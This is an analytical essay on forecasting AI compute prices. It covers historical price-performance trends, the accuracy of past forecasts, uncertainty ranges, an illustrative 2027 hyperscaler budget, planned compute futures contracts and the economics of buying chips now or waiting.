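Forecasters could have used other simple rules. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gave price-performance doubling times of 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a much longer history with a curve whose growth rate increases, and gets a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It argues that short windows capture only one technology, such as the GPU, and that every technology improves more slowly as it matures.

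| Rule applied from mid-2024 | Growth per year | Forecast for Q4 2025 | Error in log points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent growth | 6% | 1.06 | 78 too low |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 32% | 1.48 | 45 too low |
| Doubling every 2.1 years | 39% | 1.60 | 37 too low |
| Epoch AI's 2023–2025 trend, known only afterwards | 49% | 1.77 | 27 too low |
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 111% | 2.98 | 25 too high |
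| Actual | 78% | 2.32 | – |

The older trends did better than the recent growth rate of 6% because they covered several generations of chips, while the recent rate came from a period when most buyers were still buying the H100. But no steady rate forecasts well over 18 months. Even the 49% trend, which was fitted to the same data it is predicting, misses by 27 log points.

Forecasts that extend recent growth can also be too high. Performance per dollar doubled in the year to mid-2025. Extending that rate for six more months would have given 2.78 for the end of the year, about 20% above the actual figure. The 0.93-year doubling time matched the year to mid-2025 almost exactly, but growth then slowed to an annual rate of about 40%, so the match is weak evidence for the theory behind that doubling time.

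A forecaster could instead have worked from the chips themselves. In mid-2024, a forecaster who knew that the GB200 would score about 1.75 could have assumed that all other chips would stay at 0.98. The average would then rise to 1.37 if the GB200 took half of all spending, and to 1.60 if it took 80%. Both forecasts are better than extrapolating the 6%, but well short of 2.32, mainly because the GB300 took 53% of spending by the end of 2025. This is probably the best method for a one-year budget, since the chips that will dominate are often already known, but it becomes guesswork beyond the next product or two.

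### How revisions change the deflator

Published growth rates for price-performance have varied widely, even for overlapping years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated how long a tenfold fall in price would take, with very different results for different kinds of arithmetic.

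| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | 32-bit operations | 15% | 2.0× |
| AI Impacts | 16-bit operations | 26% | 3.2× |
| AI Impacts | 16-bit fused multiply-add | 58% | 10× |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 32-bit operations, all GPUs | 33% | 4.1× |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 32-bit operations, GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 5.3× |
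| Epoch AI, *Trends in machine learning hardware* | GPUs used in machine learning | 39% | 5.2× |
| Epoch AI, current | Bit-operations, weighted by spending | 49% | 7.3× |

Replacing Epoch AI's earlier rate of 39% a year with its current 49% raises a one-year estimate of real growth by 7% and a five-year estimate by 41%. The two rates differ in sample, period, unit and weighting, so the change is not a correction in the usual sense. An analyst who updates the rate partway through a series without recalculating the earlier years will show a jump in real growth that didn't happen.

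Some changes are corrections. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in a 2018 estimate by the Median Group, which the group then fixed. Zhu also corrected the annual fall in AI prices from 73 log points to 51. Because of such revisions, it is important to save the version of the index that a company used to set its budget. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the forecast was bad or the data changed.

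### What forecasters predicted in 2020 and 2022

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train AI that transforms the economy. The estimate required a forecast of how many FLOP a dollar would buy in a training run. Cotra assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years.

In 2022 Cotra raised the figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, and kept the doubling time. Hadshar lists three reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra had based the original figure on Nvidia's V100, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid a half to a third of the rental prices that Cotra had used, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half. Together these changes multiply the figure by 6 to 13.5. All three affect the starting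 level, and the changes in rental prices and utilisation are unrelated to future hardware.

The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, forecast the price of computing. Hadshar converts their median forecast to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, doubling every 4.1 years until 2050. The tournament question was about the retail price of a widely used processor, so participants had no reason to allow for bulk discounts or improvements specific to machine learning. Some also worked from outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did.

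Whose forecast of the level was best depends on what counts as the cost:

| | Year | FLOP per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 forecast | 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Superforecasters, 2022 forecast | 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra, 2022 forecast | 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Grok 4's training run | 2025 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 at full rated speed for three years, chip price only | 2025 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Cotra's 2020 figure was 2.5 times too low and Cotra's 2022 figure nearly four times too high when judged by Grok 4's training run, which includes servers, networking and imperfect utilisation. The superforecasters came closest on that measure. Judged instead by the price and rated speed of an H100, Cotra's 2022 figure was almost exact and the superforecasters' was off by a factor of five. The chip price is closer to what the tournament asked about, while Cotra was trying to predict something closer to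 the training run. Hadshar, using a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI, concluded that both 2022 forecasts were already inaccurate and that Cotra's was closer.

The forecast growth rates are easier to judge. Computation per dollar in frontier training has grown about 43% a year since 2020, or sixfold in five years. Cotra's doubling time implies fourfold growth over five years, which is 40 log points too low. The superforecasters' doubling time implies growth of only 18% a year, but they meant it as an average up to 2050, so a few years of faster growth don't refute it.

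Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra's forecasts were close for both computation per dollar and spending, but far off for algorithms, which improved about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. Over five years, the error on algorithms grows to more than 400 log points, ten times the error from the price of compute. The error in the price forecast therefore mattered little in this case. Such an error matters much more for a capital budget, which pays for hardware and not for algorithms.

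Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote that they were describing the past, not predicting the future. But they concluded from the data that a doubling time for performance per dollar below two years or above three was implausible, and they preferred about 2.5 years. Epoch AI's current figure of 1.7 years is outside that range. However, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured 32-bit operations, as Our World in Data does, and by that measure their estimated rate has recently been too fast, because the switch to Blackwell lowered performance per dollar by about 14%.

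Their results for 16-bit and 32-bit operations were so similar that they expected the two to keep improving at similar rates. They were wrong, because Nvidia went on to devote much more of each chip to short numbers. They also gave little weight to AI Impacts' estimate of fast improvement in 16-bit fused multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition in one step), because it rested on only nine data points. That estimate implies a doubling time of about 1.5 years, or 1.8 by their reading, and is the closest of the older estimates to the current figure. With so few data points, the match was partly luck, but AI Impacts was measuring the kind of arithmetic that chipmakers went on to improve.

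Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred a doubling time of 2.5 years to the faster rate for GPUs used in machine learning, partly because they suspected that researchers had started buying better GPUs. This is a good reason to exclude the faster rate from a measure of technical progress, but a reason to use it in a budget, because a company that switches to better chips gets more compute for its money.

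### From one rate to a range

Astral Codex Ten also relates Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single fixed halving time for compute prices instead of a distribution that changes over time. The same criticism applies to most budgets. A company can build a simple range instead.

1. Divide the budget by what it buys, and set aside anything with a fixed unit price in a signed contract.
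2. Check what each item costs now. Cotra's largest error was in the starting level, as was that of the superforecasters who used old prices.
3. Choose a low, a middle and a high price path for each item, in current dollars if the budget is in current dollars.
4. Compound each path over the horizon. A price that falls 25% a year falls 58% in three years, not 75%.
5. Combine the uncertainty in price with any uncertainty in spending.

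How quickly the range should widen depends on the kind of error. If the long-run trend is wrong, the error is repeated every year. A surprise in one year, such as a late chip, may have nothing to do with the next year's. For a horizon of h years, the variance of the total price change in logs is then

h² × (variance of the trend) + h × (variance of one year's surprise).

Epoch AI's interval for the trend, 36% to 66% a year, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 log points. The average performance per dollar of chips rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, or 21 and 65 log points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 30 for a single year, though with only two years of data this is little more than an informed guess. Combining the two gives a standard deviation of 31 log points over one year and 55 over three. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% range extends 1.28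 standard deviations either way, so the price could be above or below the expected price by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and 2 after three.

This range assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the others. New chip generations probably make the range a bit narrower, because a slow year tends to come before a fast one. A shortage that lasts several years would make it wider.

The middle path gives a median, which can differ from the average. If the price of compute is equally likely to halve or double, a dollar will buy either twice as much compute or half as much. The average is 1.25 times as much, even though the middle case is no change.

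### When spending and prices move together

In logs, real growth is spending growth minus the price change, so

Var(real growth) = Var(spending) + Var(price) − 2 × Cov(spending, price).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if spending and price tend to exceed their forecasts together. Analysts who treat the two forecast errors as independent leave out the last term. If heavy spending drives up prices, the covariance is positive, so these analysts overestimate how much real growth varies.

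Epoch AI's table shows this kind of offset. All the figures here are changes from the previous year in log points, in constant dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Price of performance | Computing power bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | +113 | −21 | +134 |
| 2025 | +49 | −65 | +114 |

Spending growth differed by 64 log points between the two years, but growth in computing power differed by only 20, because the price fell much less in the year when spending grew faster. Two years of data aren't enough to show that the spending caused the smaller price drop, and the timing of Blackwell would have produced the same pattern.

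The covariance can also be negative. If chips turn out cheaper than expected and companies respond by buying many more, spending is high when prices are low, and real growth varies more than it would if the errors were independent.

### A budget for 2027

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that nine large cloud companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion on capital projects in 2027. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects 60% growth from $957 billion in 2026, which works out to $1,531 billion. This total is an analyst's forecast, not a budget the companies have announced, but it can illustrate the method.

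Only part of this money buys chips. TrendForce's growth rate for 2026 implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's table puts worldwide spending on AI chips that year at $196 billion, which is about 42% of the nine companies' total. The share they spent on chips was probably somewhat lower, because other companies bought some of the chips. The example assumes that 40% of spending goes to AI chips, 25% to other equipment such as memory, storage and networking, and 35% to buildings and power in both years.

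For chips, the low price path is a 45% fall, about what happened in 2025. The middle path is a 25% fall, between the 16% fall of 2024 and the 31% trend. The high path is a 10% rise, which would require both a shortage and a slow switch to new chips. The paths for the other two categories are rougher guesses, guided by the 2026 rises in memory and computer prices.

| | 2027 spending | Price change (low, middle, high) | Growth in quantity (low, middle, high price) |
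| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | $612bn | −45%, −25%, +10% | 2.9×, 2.1×, 1.5× |
| Other equipment | $383bn | 0%, +8%, +25% | 1.6×, 1.5×, 1.3× |
| Buildings and power | $536bn | 0%, +5%, +15% | 1.6×, 1.5×, 1.4× |
| Whole budget (Fisher index) | $1,531bn | −21%, −8%, +15% | 2.0×, 1.7×, 1.4× |

On the middle path, the companies buy 2.1 times as much computing power as in 2026, but their total budget is only 1.7 times as large in real terms. Adjusting the whole budget for the change in chip prices would overstate the growth in buildings and power by 40%. Tunguz puts the cost of buildings and power at $20 billion or more per gigawatt, half of it for electrical systems. If all $536 billion went to data centres at that price, it would pay for about 27 gigawatts. If costs were 15% higher, it would pay for only 23, and the companies might have to leave some of their new chips in storage.

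So far the example treats the budget as certain. TrendForce had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027, so it has already revised its figure once. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 log points for spending and 30 for the price of chips, with the middle path unchanged:

| Assumption | Standard deviation of real growth | 80% range for growth in computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending certain | 30 log points | 1.5× to 3.1× |
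| Spending uncertain, unrelated to price | 34 | 1.4× to 3.3× |
| Heavy spending raises prices (correlation 0.5) | 26 | 1.5× to 3.0× |
| Low prices encourage spending (correlation −0.5) | 40 | 1.3× to 3.5× |

If the correlation between spending and price is 0.5, real growth is less uncertain than it would be if spending were fixed, because part of the uncertainty in price comes from spending, and spending is usually higher when prices are high. Herrera reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, which makes a positive correlation the more likely case for the industry in 2027.

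A single company with a fixed budget doesn't benefit from this offset. If its competitors spend more than expected and drive up prices, it gets less computing for the same money. Near the end of a year, its own spending is hardly uncertain. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives a range of $720 billion to $740 billion, as of the end of October, for the combined capital spending of Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, a spread of less than 3%. Nearly all of the uncertainty about how much computing such a company will get therefore comes from the price.

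## Expected compute prices in futures contracts and in the choice to wait

Bond prices provide a forecast of general inflation. An ordinary US Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, while an inflation-indexed one raises its payments in line with consumer prices. If a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4.5% and an indexed one yields 2% above inflation, the Fisher relation gives the inflation rate at which both earn the same: 1.045 / 1.02 = 1.0245, or about 2.5% a year. In 1896, Fisher similarly compared US bonds payable in gold with bonds payable in paper money.

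This "breakeven" rate is a slightly distorted forecast of inflation. Investors accept a lower yield on indexed bonds because they want protection against inflation, which pushes the breakeven rate above the inflation they expect. Indexed bonds are also harder to sell quickly, which raises their yield and pushes the breakeven rate down.

A bond linked to the price of compute would give the same kind of forecast. The closest equivalent now being prepared is a futures contract, in which a buyer and a seller agree today on a price for a later date. If an hour on an H100 rents for $2.35 now and the contract for a year ahead trades at $1.90, the contract implies a 19% fall in price.

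### The planned contracts

In August 2026 the exchange operator CME Group announced two futures contracts, one on Nvidia's H100 chip and one on the B200, a newer Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation. They use rental price indexes from Silicon Data, a company that tracks the GPU market. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month (365 / 12 × 24). A price change of one cent an hour changes the value of a contract by $7.30. Traders would be able to trade contracts for any of the next 36 months, and the contracts settle in cash, so no one has to deliver computing.

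A company that will need 1,000 H100s for a month next year could buy 1,000 contracts at $1.90 per GPU-hour. If the contracts settle at $2.40, the company receives 50 cents on each of 730,000 GPU-hours, or $365,000, which offsets the higher rent. If they settle at $1.40, it pays $365,000 and saves the same amount in rent.

CME Group planned to open trading in compute futures on 5 October 2026 but missed that date. In August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had asked for public comments on compute derivatives, with a deadline of 20 October (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026). CME Group's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when Kalshi, an exchange for betting on events, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). By late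 October the CFTC had more than 100 responses, and the exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). In mid-November CME Group's *Compute Futures* page still listed the launch as "later this year", subject to review. The contracts therefore had no trading volume and no futures curve, the line that joins the prices for successive months.

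### A curve without futures

Silicon Data already publishes a forward curve that it calculates from rental contracts of different lengths. The curve has two parts, the cost of locking in a chip for a given term and the future rents those costs imply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, if a one-year contract costs $2.35 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.20, the implied rate for the second year is $2.05, ignoring interest, because $2.35 and $2.05 average $2.20.

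The early data showed no such discount. SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* reports that long contracts cost about as much as on-demand rental, and sometimes more. Gasteizresearch's *Financing Small AI Data Centers* explains that on-demand rental normally costs more because the customer can leave at any time and the provider bears the risk of idle chips. Either buyers expected rents to rise, or they were paying extra to be sure of getting chips.

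John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, took a different view in the summer of 2026. He called compute "backwardated", meaning it costs more now than for later delivery. *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026), from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, interprets this as a premium for scarce capacity today and an expectation that supply will catch up and chips will improve. Arnold and Silicon Data could both be right, because long contracts will show almost no discount if buyers expect rents to fall 15% but will pay about that much extra for guaranteed capacity.

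### H100 rents since 2023

During the shortage of 2023, the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). Supply then improved, and cloud companies competed for customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the rent on a one-year H100 contract at a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. The rent passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 by March, a rise of 38% in five months. Some customers renewed at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. In August, MBI Deep Dives still described rents on older GPUs as much higher than most people had expected.

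SemiAnalysis bases its index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It also sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a commercial interest in the market, but it checks the survey against actual transactions.

Most of the market had expected H100 rents to fall as more Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell offered cheaper computing. A buyer in October 2025 who assumed rents would fall 30% a year would have budgeted about $1.47 an hour for March, but the actual rent was 60% higher. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and media generation, and to more expensive servers. Server makers raised prices by much more than their memory costs had risen, which suggests that higher margins, as well as higher costs, made computing more expensive. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new capacity, which tightened the rental market further.

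### A forecast for one chip

An H100 futures curve would extend a matched-model index to future dates by forecasting the rent on an unchanged chip. Most buyers instead need a forecast of what computing will cost on whichever chip they are using by then.

Suppose the H100 rents for $2.40 both now and in a year's time, and a new chip with three times the performance arrives and rents for $4.80. The H100 curve is flat, but a buyer who switches to the new chip pays $1.60 for the same amount of computing, a third less.

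If customers could switch freely, owners of H100s would have to cut their rental price to $1.60, and the futures price would reflect the new chip. This didn't happen in early 2026 because customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, leaving little to switch to. An H100 futures curve is therefore most useful as a general forecast when new chips are plentiful. In a shortage, it is still useful to a company that can't get anything newer.

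The B200 contract helps a little, since traders could compare expected rents on two generations. But Nvidia's generations last 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market*, so at least one new generation would normally arrive within the 36 months the listed contracts cover. An exchange can't list futures on a chip's rental index until the chip has a rental market.

CME Group and Silicon Data had a broader unit in mind when they announced their plans in May 2026. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a "Standardized Compute Unit" equal to one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with preset coefficients for converting other chips. A contract on that unit could have included new chips, but its price would have depended on the coefficients, and choosing those raises the same problems as choosing a performance measure for a chip index. The final contracts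 instead cover hours on a named chip.

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) mentions another possible contract, on a stated volume of tokens from a language model. If the contract also fixed the model's capability, its price would be a forecast of a capability deflator.

### Why a futures price isn't an expected price

Even for a single chip, the futures price can differ from the rent that traders expect. Neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often borrow against future rent and want protection if it falls. If they are keener to hedge than their customers, they will sell futures for less than the rent they expect. With today's rent at $2.35, a futures price of $1.90 might combine an expected rent of $2.10 with a 20-cent discount for the buyer, who takes on the risk. The futures price would then be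 19% below today's rent, although traders expected a fall of only 11%.

Arbitrage keeps the futures price of gold close to today's price plus interest and storage costs, because a trader can buy gold now and deliver it later. Unused GPU-hours can't be stored, so the price of compute futures can more freely reflect expectations about future prices, but it can also drift further from those expectations when few people trade.

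The indexes also have weaknesses. The CFTC's preliminary view is that most prices are set in private deals and that a few large companies may be able to move prices. Some published indexes also rely partly on the rates that cloud companies post. A former trader told Transformer that a provider could keep its GPU rate high while quietly discounting storage in the same package. In a thin market, a few such deals could shift the index. GPU-hours aren't uniform either. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by up to 38%.

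The largest gap is between on-demand and contract rents. CME Group's futures use on-demand rates at neoclouds, but SemiAnalysis reports that most rental spending goes through longer contracts. Providers change on-demand prices only occasionally. When demand rises, they sell out first and raise the price later, so an on-demand index can stay flat even when no one can rent a chip at the published rate. In early 2026 some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, but CME Group's index excludes Amazon and the other very large cloud companies.

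A change in the on-demand index may not affect the costs of an AI company with a five-year contract at a fixed rate. Augment, which comments on private technology companies, argues that the leading AI developers are insulated from hourly prices and that their main risk is forecasting demand wrongly. If so, a futures curve would be more useful to a start-up that rents by the month than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

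### Interest measured in compute

A company with cash also has to forecast the price of compute when it decides whether to buy now or wait. Fisher pointed out that a rate of interest can be stated in wheat, or any other good, as well as in money. For compute,

1 + compute rate of interest = (1 + money rate of interest) / (1 + change in the price of compute).

If a dollar saved for a year earns 5% and compute gets 30% cheaper, the dollar buys 50% more compute at the end of the year (1.05 / 0.70 = 1.50). If compute gets 10% more expensive, it buys about 4.5% less (1.05 / 1.10 = 0.955). Someone who kept cash at 5% from October 2025 to March 2026 instead of renting H100s could afford 26% fewer H100 hours at the end.

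Even when the compute rate of interest is high, a company should wait only if the saving exceeds the value of having the result sooner. Consider a job that costs $1 million today. If compute will be 30% cheaper in a year, the company can set aside $667,000 now, earn 5% interest and pay the $700,000 bill. Waiting saves $333,000, so the company should run the job now only if having the result a year sooner is worth more than that. If compute will instead be 10% more expensive, waiting adds $48,000 to the cost even after interest, and it delays the result.

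Buying chips is slightly different because they last for years. Suppose an installed chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and equivalent equipment will cost $35,000 next year. A buyer who waits saves $15,000 and earns $2,500 in interest but loses a year's use. That $17,500 works out to $2.00 for each of the 8,760 hours in a year. Ignoring wear, the buyer should buy now if they expect each hour of use to be worth more than $2.00 after electricity and other running costs. H100 rents rose from below $2.00 an hour to above it in the winter of 2025–26, so a modest change in rents can reverse the decision.

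If the same equipment will cost $55,000 next year, buying now saves $2,500 even if the chips sit idle, as long as storage is cheap. Buying early can make a shortage worse. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which reduces supply and pushes prices up further.

### The longest sensible training run

Developers face a similar choice when they schedule a training run. If a model is due on a given date, starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but starting later lets the developer use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that starting later is better if a run would otherwise last more than 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

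The calculation assumes that the developer fixes its methods and hardware at the start. If the effective compute available per month grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts T years before the release date produces effective compute in proportion to

T × e^(−gT).

The first factor is the length of the run, and the second is the penalty for using older technology. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and T is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Other assumptions give different limits:

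| Algorithmic gain per year | Change in the price of compute per year | Longest sensible run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | −26% (Epoch AI's assumption) | 8.6 months |
| 3× | −31% | 8.2 months |
| 3× | +10% | 12.0 months |
| 10× | −26% | 4.6 months |

The expected price of compute matters less here than the expected pace of algorithmic progress. The limit is also soft, since by Epoch AI's figures a 12-month run gives only 6% less effective compute than an 8.6-month run. A 6-month run gives about as much effective compute as the 12-month run with half the chip-hours, so a developer that pays by the hour should stop well short of the limit.

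Epoch AI notes that developers can now add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the hardware part of the argument, though buying chips at any point still means giving up better ones later. Frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to use more chips at once to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

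### What purchases reveal

A company that buys chips today has decided that a year's use is worth more than it would save by waiting a year. In the $50,000 example, it might expect prices to fall 30% and value each hour at more than $2.00. Or it might expect prices to rise 10% and place almost no value on the first year's use. It would buy in either case, so the purchase doesn't reveal its price forecast.

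Meta's heavy buying is therefore compatible with Arnold's belief that compute will get cheaper. MBI Deep Dives points out that Meta uses its chips to improve its models and sell advertising, and that losing two years to Google and OpenAI could cost far more than it would save on chips. Commodity traders call the benefit of having a good now, instead of a promise of it later, its convenience yield. Power, land and chip allocations also take years to secure, and a company that waits for lower prices starts that process late. Buying early is less risky because a buyer that overestimates its needs can sometimes rent out the surplus, as xAI did to Anthropic and Google.

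Long contracts are also ambiguous evidence of expected prices. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts for four years and that AI companies were agreeing to pay more than 20% in advance. These buyers may have expected rents to keep rising, or they may have expected rents to fall but wanted to be certain of having chips.

A choice between two contracts for the same chips would be better evidence. Suppose a cloud company offers three years of H100 capacity either at a fixed $2.20 an hour or at the market rate, currently $2.35. The customer gets the chips on the same day either way, so the value of being first doesn't affect the choice. Customers who take the fixed price either expect the market rate to average more than $2.20 or are willing to pay for a predictable bill. As with comparisons of ordinary and inflation-indexed bonds, it is hard to separate the forecast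 from the price of certainty.
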